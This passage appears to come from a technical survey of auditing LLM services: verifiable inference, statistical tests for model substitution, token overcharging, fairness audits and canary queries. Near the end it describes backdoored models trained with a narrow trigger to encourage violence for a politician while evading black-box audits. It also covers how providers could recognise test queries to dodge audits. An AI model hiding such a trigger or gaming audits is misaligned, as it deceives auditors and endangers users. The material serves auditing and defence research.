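Two more elaborate schemes also assume public or widely shared weights. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which many independent computers share the work of running a model. The computers commit to their hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, by publishing Merkle roots on a blockchain. A verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that anyone can check, then selects positions in the text. Other computers re-run the model and compare their hidden states with the committed ones at those positions. These checkers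 must also reveal some of their own results, so that they can't approve everything without doing the work. One honest checker is enough to expose cheating, and the network can settle a dispute with a ZK proof.

The checkers in VeriLLM hold the same parts of the model as the computers they check, so the scheme does not keep the weights secret from them. The paper's estimate that checking takes about 1% of the compute used for inference also looks optimistic, since the three- to fivefold speed-up that Karvonen and colleagues cite implies 20 to 33%. The lower figure may compare the time for a single request, whereas a busy server generates many answers at once and so uses its GPUs more efficiently. An auditor should plan for the higher figure.

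In the second scheme, the checker doesn't have to run the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) presents Priveri, which uses multiparty computation to hide a user's prompt from the computers that process it. The user inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. The sentinels can't influence the real prompt, and the provider can't tell which tokens they are. The user then compares the sentinels' logits with a list that a trusted party prepared in advance.

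The sentinels distinguish models clearly. Honest runs differed from the list by at most 10.9 on the researchers' distance measure, while a single step of further training produced a distance of at least 471. But a provider could skip some of the real tokens. With a 100-token prompt, a provider that skips one token at random has a 97% chance of leaving all three sentinels in place. Pal and colleagues therefore add a hidden signal, chosen from 100 possibilities, to every real token and train a small program to recover it from the model's output.

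That program is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent and the user required a correct result for all 128 tokens of a prompt, about 72% of honest runs would fail, so the user has to tolerate some errors. With this protection, one pass through Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, but generating 100 tokens still took about 38 minutes. The protection also requires that at least one of the computers not collude with the others.

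Priveri protects the user's prompt, and Pal and colleagues assume that the model is public. Priveri's list of expected logits could also help check a secret model, since a trusted party could inspect the weights once and prepare the list for others. The stronger version would need changes, because the user has to apply the model's output layer and so needs part of the weights.

### Replay when the weights are secret

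The most direct way to audit a confidential model is to give its weights to a checker that both sides trust. If a mortgage lender gave its regulator a simple formula, such as the logistic regression that Uddin and colleagues studied, the regulator could re-run every decision on an ordinary computer instead of taking a sample. Re-running a large language model requires expensive GPUs and much stricter security, and its owner may refuse to release the weights at all.

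The checker can also run inside a TEE. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this for the provider's own verification server, and an outside audit could do the same. The provider encrypts the weights for the TEE, the auditor supplies a sample of prompts and answers, and the TEE returns only the average score. The provider can keep serving customers on ordinary GPUs, since only the replays need confidential hardware. Unlike a benchmark run in a TEE, this tests answers that customers received, so it helps close the deployment integrity gap.

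A provider with a stolen attestation key could still forge a perfect score, so a neutral party should hold the machine. If the provider serves customers on A100s, which have no confidential mode, the TEE has to use a different GPU, and small deviations become harder to detect. The provider must also commit to its hidden instructions before it answers. Otherwise, it could have a cheaper model write the answer and then give the TEE a hidden instruction to repeat that exact text. The claimed model would then assign every word a high probability, keeping the score low.

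Song avoids trusted hardware by moving the comparison into a zero-knowledge proof. FlashProve-Next re-computes randomly selected pieces of the provider's actual floating-point run inside the proof and allows for normal rounding differences. In tests on five models, it rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix arithmetic. One proof for a 600-million-parameter model took 450 seconds. Song has not yet shown that this version of the prover keeps the weights secret. Under the default settings, a provider could also replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass, which is enough to turn an approval into a rejection.

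## Statistical tests that see only the model's answers

Replay requires a copy of the model and, to check individual word choices, the provider's seed. A customer of a commercial service usually has only its prompts and the answers, but it can still test whether those answers look like a sample from the claimed model. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the audit.

Customers have some reason to doubt that they are getting the model they were promised. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 responded like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

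### Null hypothesis, power and false positives

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the claimed model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the service gives it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test the null hypothesis that the two are equal:

$$H_0:\quad P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all audit prompts } x \text{ and answers } y$$

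The auditor rejects this hypothesis, and flags the service, only if the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce such answers.

If 100 auditors independently test an honest service and five flag it by chance, the test's false-positive rate is 5%. If the service secretly switches to a 4-bit version of the model and 77 of the auditors flag it, the test's power against that substitution is 77%. A test that ignored the answers and flagged 5% of services at random would have a power of 5%, so a test whose power is no higher than its false-positive rate can't detect the substitution. A pass is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the auditor knows the test's power.

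### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues collect several answers to each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model. They then check whether answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source. To measure similarity they use a string kernel, a function that scores how alike two texts are. Theirs counts the positions at which both texts have the same token or character. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

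$$\text{MMD}=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

where $\bar k_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar k_{QQ}$ between two answers from the service, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ between one of each.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "loan approved today" and "loan approved now", and the service answers with "loan refused today" and "loan refused later". The two reference answers match in two word positions, as do the two service answers. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

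To find out whether 1.5 is large, the auditor shuffles the labels that show which source each answer came from. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels make no difference, and any other division of the answers should score about as high. Four answers can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which score 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The true division scores highest, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so it is no evidence of cheating. With ten answers from each source there are 92,378 divisions, and the auditor tries perhaps 1,000 of them at random. It flags the service if fewer than 5% score as high as the true one.

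In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It detected every switch to an unrelated model, but only about three in four switches between two Llama models.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 of nine companies' endpoints for Meta's Llama models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they flagged 11 as differing from Meta's released weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from that of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5's was. All the endpoints run by Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded that company.

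### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor runs the reference model 100 times on the same prompt and scores all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, the auditor uses the reference model to rank every token in the vocabulary from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For example, a three-token answer with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 4)/3 = 0.46.

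The auditor then works out where the service's answer falls among the reference answers. Suppose there are only four of these, with scores of 0.21, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.80, and the service's answer scores 0.46. One reference answer is lower and two are tied. A random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4, settles the tie:

$$r=\frac{1+0.4\times 2}{4}=0.45$$

If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is just another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall anywhere. Over many prompts, the values of $r$ should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a substitute often picks tokens that the reference model rates as unlikely, they bunch up near 1. The auditor sorts the $n$ values and measures their distance from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

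$$\omega^2=(r_1-e_1)^2+(r_2-e_2)^2+\dots+(r_n-e_n)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th smallest value, and $e_i=(i-0.5)/n$ is where it would lie if the spread were perfectly even.

Here are two invented services, each tested on four prompts:

| Sorted value | Even spread | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2nd | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 3rd | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
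| 4th | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| ω² | | 0.03 | 0.61 |

With four prompts, an honest service exceeds about 0.45 in only 5% of audits, so the auditor flags B and passes A. Unlike the seed-synchronized replay of Karvonen and colleagues, the test needs no shared random numbers, but it does need a lot of local computation. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per audit, which means generating 10,000 short reference answers.

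### Mixing real and substitute answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) tried several ways of detecting a substitute model and found that most fail when the substitute is a quantized version of the original. They trained four text classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was 48 to 52%, about the same as guessing (50%). Classifiers of this kind can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

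Asking the model what it is doesn't work either. The models named their family and developer, but gave their size or level of quantization correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made them give a false name. Benchmark scores barely changed with quantization, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

MMD did better on large models, but only when the provider substituted most of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit version and the rest from the real model, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported a far higher median power, which also covers watermarked and 4-bit models.

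Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test with such mixing in mind. They varied the deviation rate c (here, the share of answers from the substitute) from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. Each test could use 100 requests to the service. The rank test used 100 different prompts, while MMD used ten prompts ten times each.

| Substitute | Rank test: average power | MMD: average power |
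|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test was clearly better than MMD for two of the 4-bit models, but neither test detected 8-bit versions well. The rank test's advantage was more consistent when the provider added a hidden prompt that switches off a model's safety training, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. The comparison is slightly unfair to MMD, because Gao and colleagues used 250 requests to reach their published power.

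### Honest services differ too

An honest provider may run the claimed model with its own system prompt, a different temperature or a penalty on repeated words. Each one alters the distribution of answers, so the null hypothesis is false even though the provider has not swapped the model.

Small formatting differences can cause a test to flag a model. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, and MMD flagged the service in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged it in 21% of trials. The rank test had flagged it in 19% of trials before the correction, but a system prompt can badly mislead that test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, gave an honest copy of Ministral 3 14B the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and the rank test flagged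 the copy in 97% of audits.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) count a range of settings as honest. They generated answers under 16 to 19 configurations and set the threshold so that an audit would flag each one at most 5% of the time. With 200 requests per audit, MMD and the rank test, adapted to the same standard, had zero power against a provider that substituted 10% of its answers.

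Their own test measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model. It fits a temperature to the whole batch, which accounts for differences that affect every answer, and counts the answers that still stand out by more than three standard deviations. In one set-up, the auditor flags a service if more than seven of 200 answers stand out. If a provider substitutes 10% of the answers, about 20 are substitutes, and roughly eight of those must stand out for the auditor to flag the service.

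The test flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, posing as its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. On long answers from one of its two deployments, the test's power never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. The test also rarely flagged 4-bit services on short answers. Cheating becomes harder to detect as an auditor accepts more settings as honest, because more of it resembles an accepted setting.

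### Bills that the text cannot confirm

Even a customer who gets the right model may pay too much, because most services charge by the token and the same text can be divided into different numbers of tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". The provider could claim that the model wrote "Morocco" as "Mor", "oc" and "co", and bill for six tokens without changing the text the customer sees. (The paper gives the total as seven, but the division it prints has six.)

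An auditor who has the model's token probabilities can estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text and compare that with the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues detected overcharging this way within about 70 answers, with a false-positive rate below 5%. But the probabilities come from the weights or from the provider, so an ordinary customer can't run this test on a secret model. The group's earlier paper, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), proposes charging by the character, which anyone can count.

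A provider can also pad its answers and bill accurately for the longer text. Chen and colleagues showed that a hidden instruction to elaborate, among other methods, made answers at least ten times as long with little loss of accuracy. Customers can't detect this from the length alone, since they don't know how long the answer would have been without padding.

The audit they published in September 2026 relies on a saturation effect. Asking for more detail makes an ordinary answer much longer but barely lengthens one that is already padded. The auditor asks each of 20 questions twice, once as written and once with a request for a longer answer. A question scores 2 if the second answer is no longer than the first, 1 if it is up to about 60% longer, and 0 otherwise. The auditor adds the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3.

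On four open-weight models, the audit's statistical power averaged 85.1% across all shares of padded requests, and its false-positive rate averaged below 2%. But the false-positive rate was 7.3% for one model with a harmless system prompt. The audit relies on the reported token counts being correct, so it would not detect the "Morocco" trick.

Chen and colleagues then tested 15 resellers of OpenAI's models and flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove padding, and the pattern of results is another reason for caution. All four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini scored zero, while every flagged service advertised a GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 model. A service is flagged if its answers lengthen only modestly on as few as three of the 20 questions, and the newer models may respond less to the request for detail than the open-weight models used to set the threshold. An auditor should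 run the same questions on OpenAI's own service before accusing a reseller.

### Comparing a service with itself

The padding audit needs no reference copy because it compares two answers from the same service. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses the same idea to check reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers. Higher effort costs more. The paper's test, SWAP, sends a puzzle to the service twice, in random order, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower effort, and a program scores both answers.

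The null hypothesis is that the provider cheats. The auditor sends pairs of requests, one asking for high effort and one for low. If the provider secretly gives both the same low effort, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each pair, bets part of it that the high-effort answer will be better. Ties leave the money unchanged. If the provider is cheating in this way, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop and certify the service once it does. With the money spread evenly over all possible stakes, six straight wins bring it to 18.1 units and seven bring it to 31.9. Certification therefore takes at least seven pairs, or 14 requests, which is the smallest number in the experiments.

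SWAP certified 20 of 27 models, so a failure doesn't by itself show that the provider cheated. Six of seven commercial resellers failed for at least one model. In a controlled trial, SWAP wrongly certified 3.7% of downgraded services. But certification shows only that the expensive request got better treatment than the cheap one. If a provider replaces "max" with "high" and the auditor compares it with "low", the answer to the expensive request will still usually be better. The auditor should therefore compare with the next level down, although the smaller difference in quality will take more requests to detect.

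### Where the reference comes from

An auditor can't tell from a service's answers alone which model wrote them, so most tests for model substitution compare the answers with a reference from outside the service. The rank test and the test by Mei and colleagues need the claimed model's probabilities, which in practice limits them to models with public weights. MMD needs only sample answers. These can come from the same service at an earlier date, but the auditor then learns only whether the service has changed.

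When a model is secret, an auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares models' answers to questions at the edge of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test of 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. IRIS, the test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, prompts a model for random numbers and strings, because models produce different patterns when told to be random. For pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough, its average power was 85% when 30% of the answers came from a substitute, with 1.7% false positives.

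These tests can expose a dishonest reseller, but they could miss the change if the developer itself switched models, because the reference answers would change too. A mortgage lender's private scoring model has no official service to compare with, so a regulator would first need a trusted copy or a set of answers collected under supervision.

### When the provider recognises the test

All the power figures assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks and identity questions, and send the matches to the real model. MMD is easy to spot because it repeats each prompt about ten times. Requests for long series of random digits also stand out because few customers make them. If the real model answers every test request, the provider passes no matter how many requests the auditor sends.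 In a fairness audit, a provider that recognises the test can also falsify its answers.

The rank test is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary prompts, each sent once. But Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows the method, and they suggest that such a provider could use the real model for prompts likely to give unusual ranks. A provider could also train its substitute model to pass. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

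If the weights are public, a customer can apply the rank test or the test by Mei and colleagues to answers it received in normal use. The provider then has no test queries to recognise, which removes the easiest way to evade the audit, but the tests don't bound the chance that a well-trained substitute passes. A flagged difference is weak evidence in a dispute, because it may come from a system prompt and because the customer could have altered the saved answers unless the provider signed them. However, testing takes little effort, and a flag gives the customer a reason to demand a proof or an attestation for further answers.

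## Measuring a model's behaviour when the provider may falsify its answers

An auditor who knows which model produced an answer still has to find out how often that model makes mistakes, or whether it treats two groups differently. Auditors usually test such property claims by asking the model many questions and scoring the answers. If the provider is honest, the auditor mainly has to work out how many answers are needed, but a dishonest provider can make even a large test give a false result by changing a handful of answers.

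### How many answers an honest audit needs

Suppose a regulator wants to know a lender's error rate $p$ and measures a rate $\hat p$ on $n$ applicants drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measurement is off by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For an error rate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the regulator sets $t=0.01$ and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives

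$$n=\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 18{,}400$$

Proving 18,400 answers of 1,024 tokens each at FlashProve's speed would occupy one H100 for about two days. Ten times the precision requires 100 times as many answers, or 1.84 million.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true error rate is, so the sample sizes it gives are conservative. If the regulator already knows that the rate is around 5%, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,800 answers. Measuring a fairness gap takes more, because the approval rates of both groups are uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 36,900 applicants from each group to measure the gap to within one point. With only 200 from each, the margin of error is about 14 points.

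All these figures assume that the regulator samples from the people the lender serves. A benchmark of 18,400 questions written for the audit gives a precise error rate for questions of that kind, but the rate among customers may differ considerably.

### Failures too rare to show up

Often the auditor hopes to see no failures, for instance when it tests whether a chatbot helps people build weapons. By the same arithmetic as for sampled audits, a model with a failure rate of $3/n$ has about a 5% chance of completing $n$ independent trials without a failure. So after $n$ trials without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 such trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

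Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. In an AI audit, a program usually classifies the answers. If it detects only half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

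To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, an auditor needs three million answers without a failure, and proving them all with FlashProve would take one H100 about 320 days. If the rate is one in a million, an audit of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of finding a failure. Yet at that rate, a service that handles a million queries a day would produce one harmful answer a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

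They also showed how much harmful behaviour can be missed by testing only one answer per question. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, taking each model's most likely answer and then sampling 10,000 answers to each request. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one sampled answer was harmful for 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The program that judged the answers may have wrongly flagged some of them as harmful. If it did so for one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the program's error rate is well below that, at least on Olmo's answers.

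Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely in the original. The original's rate is then about $0.1\times 0.001$, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. But it requires access to the model's activations and probabilities, so an outside auditor can't use it through an ordinary chat service.

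Another option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and measure how the highest probability grows as they add queries. They then project that trend to up to 1,000 times more queries than they tested. Such a forecast can warn a developer of a coming problem, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that three million clean answers would.

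An auditor who sees only prompts and answers can search for bad answers in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts with the worst answers in each round and generate similar ones for the next. If an auditor keeps the worst 10% in each of three rounds, and 20% of the final batch crosses the danger threshold, the estimate is $0.1^3\times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write extremely long answers. But the prompts are strings of tokens that a random process picks from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

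### Hiding a fairness gap with two changed answers

All of these methods assume that the answers are genuine. Suppose a lender's model approves 120 of 200 white applicants and 90 of 200 nonwhite applicants in an audit, a gap of 0.15, and the regulator allows a gap of up to 0.14. The lender can report two of the nonwhite applicants' rejections as approvals. Nonwhite approvals then rise to 92 of 200, the gap falls to 0.14, and the lender passes without changing its model.

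Godinot and colleagues prove the general rule. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so the provider gets the most from each change in the smaller group. If the true gap on the test set is $\Delta$, the tolerance is $\theta$ and the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ members, the provider has to change at least

$$m=(|\Delta|-\theta)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were nonwhite, one changed answer would be enough.

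In their real-world example, Meta cleaned up the results that Japanese regulators saw when they searched for scam advertisements in the Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Reuters investigation, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, draws on internal documents, one of which describes these searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. After a few months of deletions, Meta's staff found fewer than 100 fraudulent advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days. Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, and Meta adopted the method in other countries.

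A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the company had removed these advertisements from its platforms as well, and that fewer scams in the library therefore meant fewer scams overall. Meta did delete the advertisements, and it did not give the regulators a false answer. But because it removed scams where it knew the regulators would search, their searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere. A provider that knows an auditor's test questions can do the same by correcting its model's answers to those questions only.

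### Canary queries

One defence is to include some canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. For instance, it may have put them to the provider's public service earlier, as an ordinary customer. If the provider's answer in the audit differs, the auditor has caught it. With $k$ canaries among $n$ queries, $m$ changed answers, and a probability $q$ that the provider fails to recognise a canary, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of detection as

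$$P=1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

This is the same formula as for sampled audits, with $m/n$ as the deviation rate c, $q$ as the detection probability d, and $k$ as the number of audits. If the provider changes two of 400 answers and the auditor uses five canaries with $q=0.8$, the chance of detection is only 2%. To reach 95%, the auditor would need to make nearly all 400 queries canaries, and an auditor who already knew that many answers would have little need for the audit.

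Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking crowd workers for the answers to canaries. That works only if the model almost always agrees with the workers. One model in their experiments, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is right 67% of the time. If the auditor used the correct outcomes as canary answers, an honest provider's answers would contradict about a third of them.

### R²esPIR: hiding which answers the auditor reads

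Godinot and colleagues' protocol, R²esPIR, keeps the provider from learning which answers count:

1. The auditor and provider agree on a candidate set, a list of cases much longer than the audit needs.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole list and fixes the resulting labels with a commitment.
3. The auditor picks a random part of the list and retrieves only those labels, without revealing which ones it picked.
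4. It computes the fairness gap from them and passes or fails the provider.

The third step uses private information retrieval (PIR). Suppose the provider's labels are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the provider. The encryption lets the provider multiply each entry by the corresponding label and add up the results without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The provider does the same work whichever label the auditor wants, so it learns nothing about the choice.

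The protocol Godinot and colleagues describe seems to let the auditor learn more labels than it asks for, although they say it doesn't. The provider stores the labels in a table and answers each query by encrypting a whole column. Ordinary PIR doesn't stop the auditor from decrypting the rest of that column, so a provider that wants to limit what it reveals should ask for an additional safeguard.

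The retrieval itself took about 1 millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic per query with a 128-kilobyte database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no labels. At 8 gigabytes, a query took 3.6 seconds. These measurements exclude the preparation and the computing needed to run the model on the longer list. That computing is trivial for a credit-scoring formula, but a large language model needs five times as much of it when the list is five times as long as the audit.

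### How much harder cheating becomes

A provider that doesn't know which labels the auditor will read has to spread its changes over the whole list. Let $L_{\min}$ be the size of the smaller group on the list, and $\delta$ the risk of failing the audit that the provider is willing to take. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following number of changes is enough to pass with probability at least $1-\delta$:

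$$m=\left(|\Delta|-\theta+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)L_{\min}$$

With a list of 2,000 applicants, an audit of 400, equal groups and an excess gap of 0.01, the formula implies that the provider needs 220 changes instead of two for a 95% chance of passing. Five canaries with $q=0.8$ would then catch the provider 37% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues present this as the number of answers a cheating provider *must* falsify, but the theorem shows only that falsifying that many is sufficient. A normal approximation suggests that falsifying about 84 would be enough if approval rates are near 50%. Five canaries would detect this 16% of the time, which is still much better than 2%.

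The improvement comes from random sampling, not from the length of the list. Canaries detect changes according to their share of all answers, and ten changes in 2,000 are the same share as two in 400. Ten changes would bring the gap on the list down to the tolerance, but the gap in a random sample is about as likely to be above the tolerance as below it, so the provider would fail about half the time. To pass reliably, it has to make extra changes as a safety margin. Because of the same randomness, an honest lender whose gap is 0.01 below the tolerance would fail an audit of this size about 41% of the time.

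Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public datasets and calculated how many answers a provider would have to change to hide half of each model's fairness gap. The table shows five of the seven cases. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and HateDay contains Twitter posts.

| Dataset and group | Changes needed: ordinary audit | R²esPIR | Caught with 50 canaries: ordinary audit | R²esPIR |
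|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit-card default, marital status | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are calculated from the canary formula, not measured in trials where someone tried to cheat. R²esPIR roughly doubles the low rates because Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider removes the entire gap instead of half, which doubles the share of changed answers. They assume this because the theorem's safety margin is larger than the tolerance in all seven cases, so the provider would need a gap below zero.

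The method is weakest in cases like HateDay, where the model's gap was only 0.008 and the smaller group made up 8% of the list, so the provider needed to change only a few answers. Even 50 canaries rarely caught the changes. Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing equal numbers from each group where possible.

### Where the labels come from

R²esPIR does not prove that the labels come from the model the provider uses for its customers. The commitment stops the provider from changing a label once the audit begins, but the provider could already have edited the labels by hand or produced them with a fairer model. Only canaries that the auditor collected from the public service connect the labels to the model in use.

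Godinot and colleagues would prefer a system that runs the committed model on encrypted queries, so that the provider never sees the questions, but they consider this too slow for now. The auditor could add a less computationally intensive check by demanding ZK proofs for a random selection of labels after the provider has fixed the whole list. If 84 of 2,000 labels were false, 70 exact proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The proofs would connect the labels to the committed weights, but the auditor would still need evidence that customers get the same model.

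### Harmful behaviour that the questions never trigger

A model can also pass an audit without any interference from the provider if it misbehaves only in situations that the auditor doesn't test. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already showed extreme intentions that would help that politician.

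After training, each model encouraged the user in about 70% of 200 conversations that met the conditions. The rate was at most 2.5% without the extreme intentions and at most 1% with a different politician. In ordinary conversations, the models behaved almost exactly like the originals.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only prompts and answers. They asked the models directly about secret loyalties, began a confession for them to complete, and let them write both sides of a conversation, among other techniques. They repeated each technique with different amounts of inside knowledge:

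| What the auditor knew | Share of attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user that triggers the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician's name | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so by the rule of three, a single 0% result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. But every model and technique in the first three rows scored zero, so it is unlikely that any of the techniques worked well. An automated auditing agent called Petri did no better without inside knowledge. When it was told both the politician and the trigger, it drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of its attempts on the three main models. However, a version of the smallest model without the special training also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of attempts, so even with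 inside knowledge, Petri did not clearly identify a loyal model.

A larger random sample would help only if it contained the trigger. If one conversation in 100,000 meets the conditions and the model then misbehaves 70% of the time, the auditor would need about 430,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing likely combinations of beneficiary and trigger instead. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries with 50 triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 100,000 conversations and would work only if the list included the right combination.

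Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples from each mixture. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the most alarming rating were harmful. At 3.125%, one of the three samples with that rating was harmful. The counts are small, and the researchers cite other work suggesting that an attacker could disguise such data, but one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation.

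### Why proofs and trusted hardware cannot repair the test set

ZK proofs and TEEs would both stop a lender from changing two answers, as long as the audit fixes the model in advance and the hardware is sound. But neither helps detect a secret loyalty that the test questions don't trigger. If Lamerton and Roger had demanded a ZK proof for every harmless answer, the loyal models could have supplied valid ones, because they did give those answers. An attestation would also confirm that the approved test program ran on the right weights and found nothing. With 18,400 proved answers, the auditor would have an accurate failure rate for the kind of question it asked, but no information about how the model responds to users with extreme intentions.

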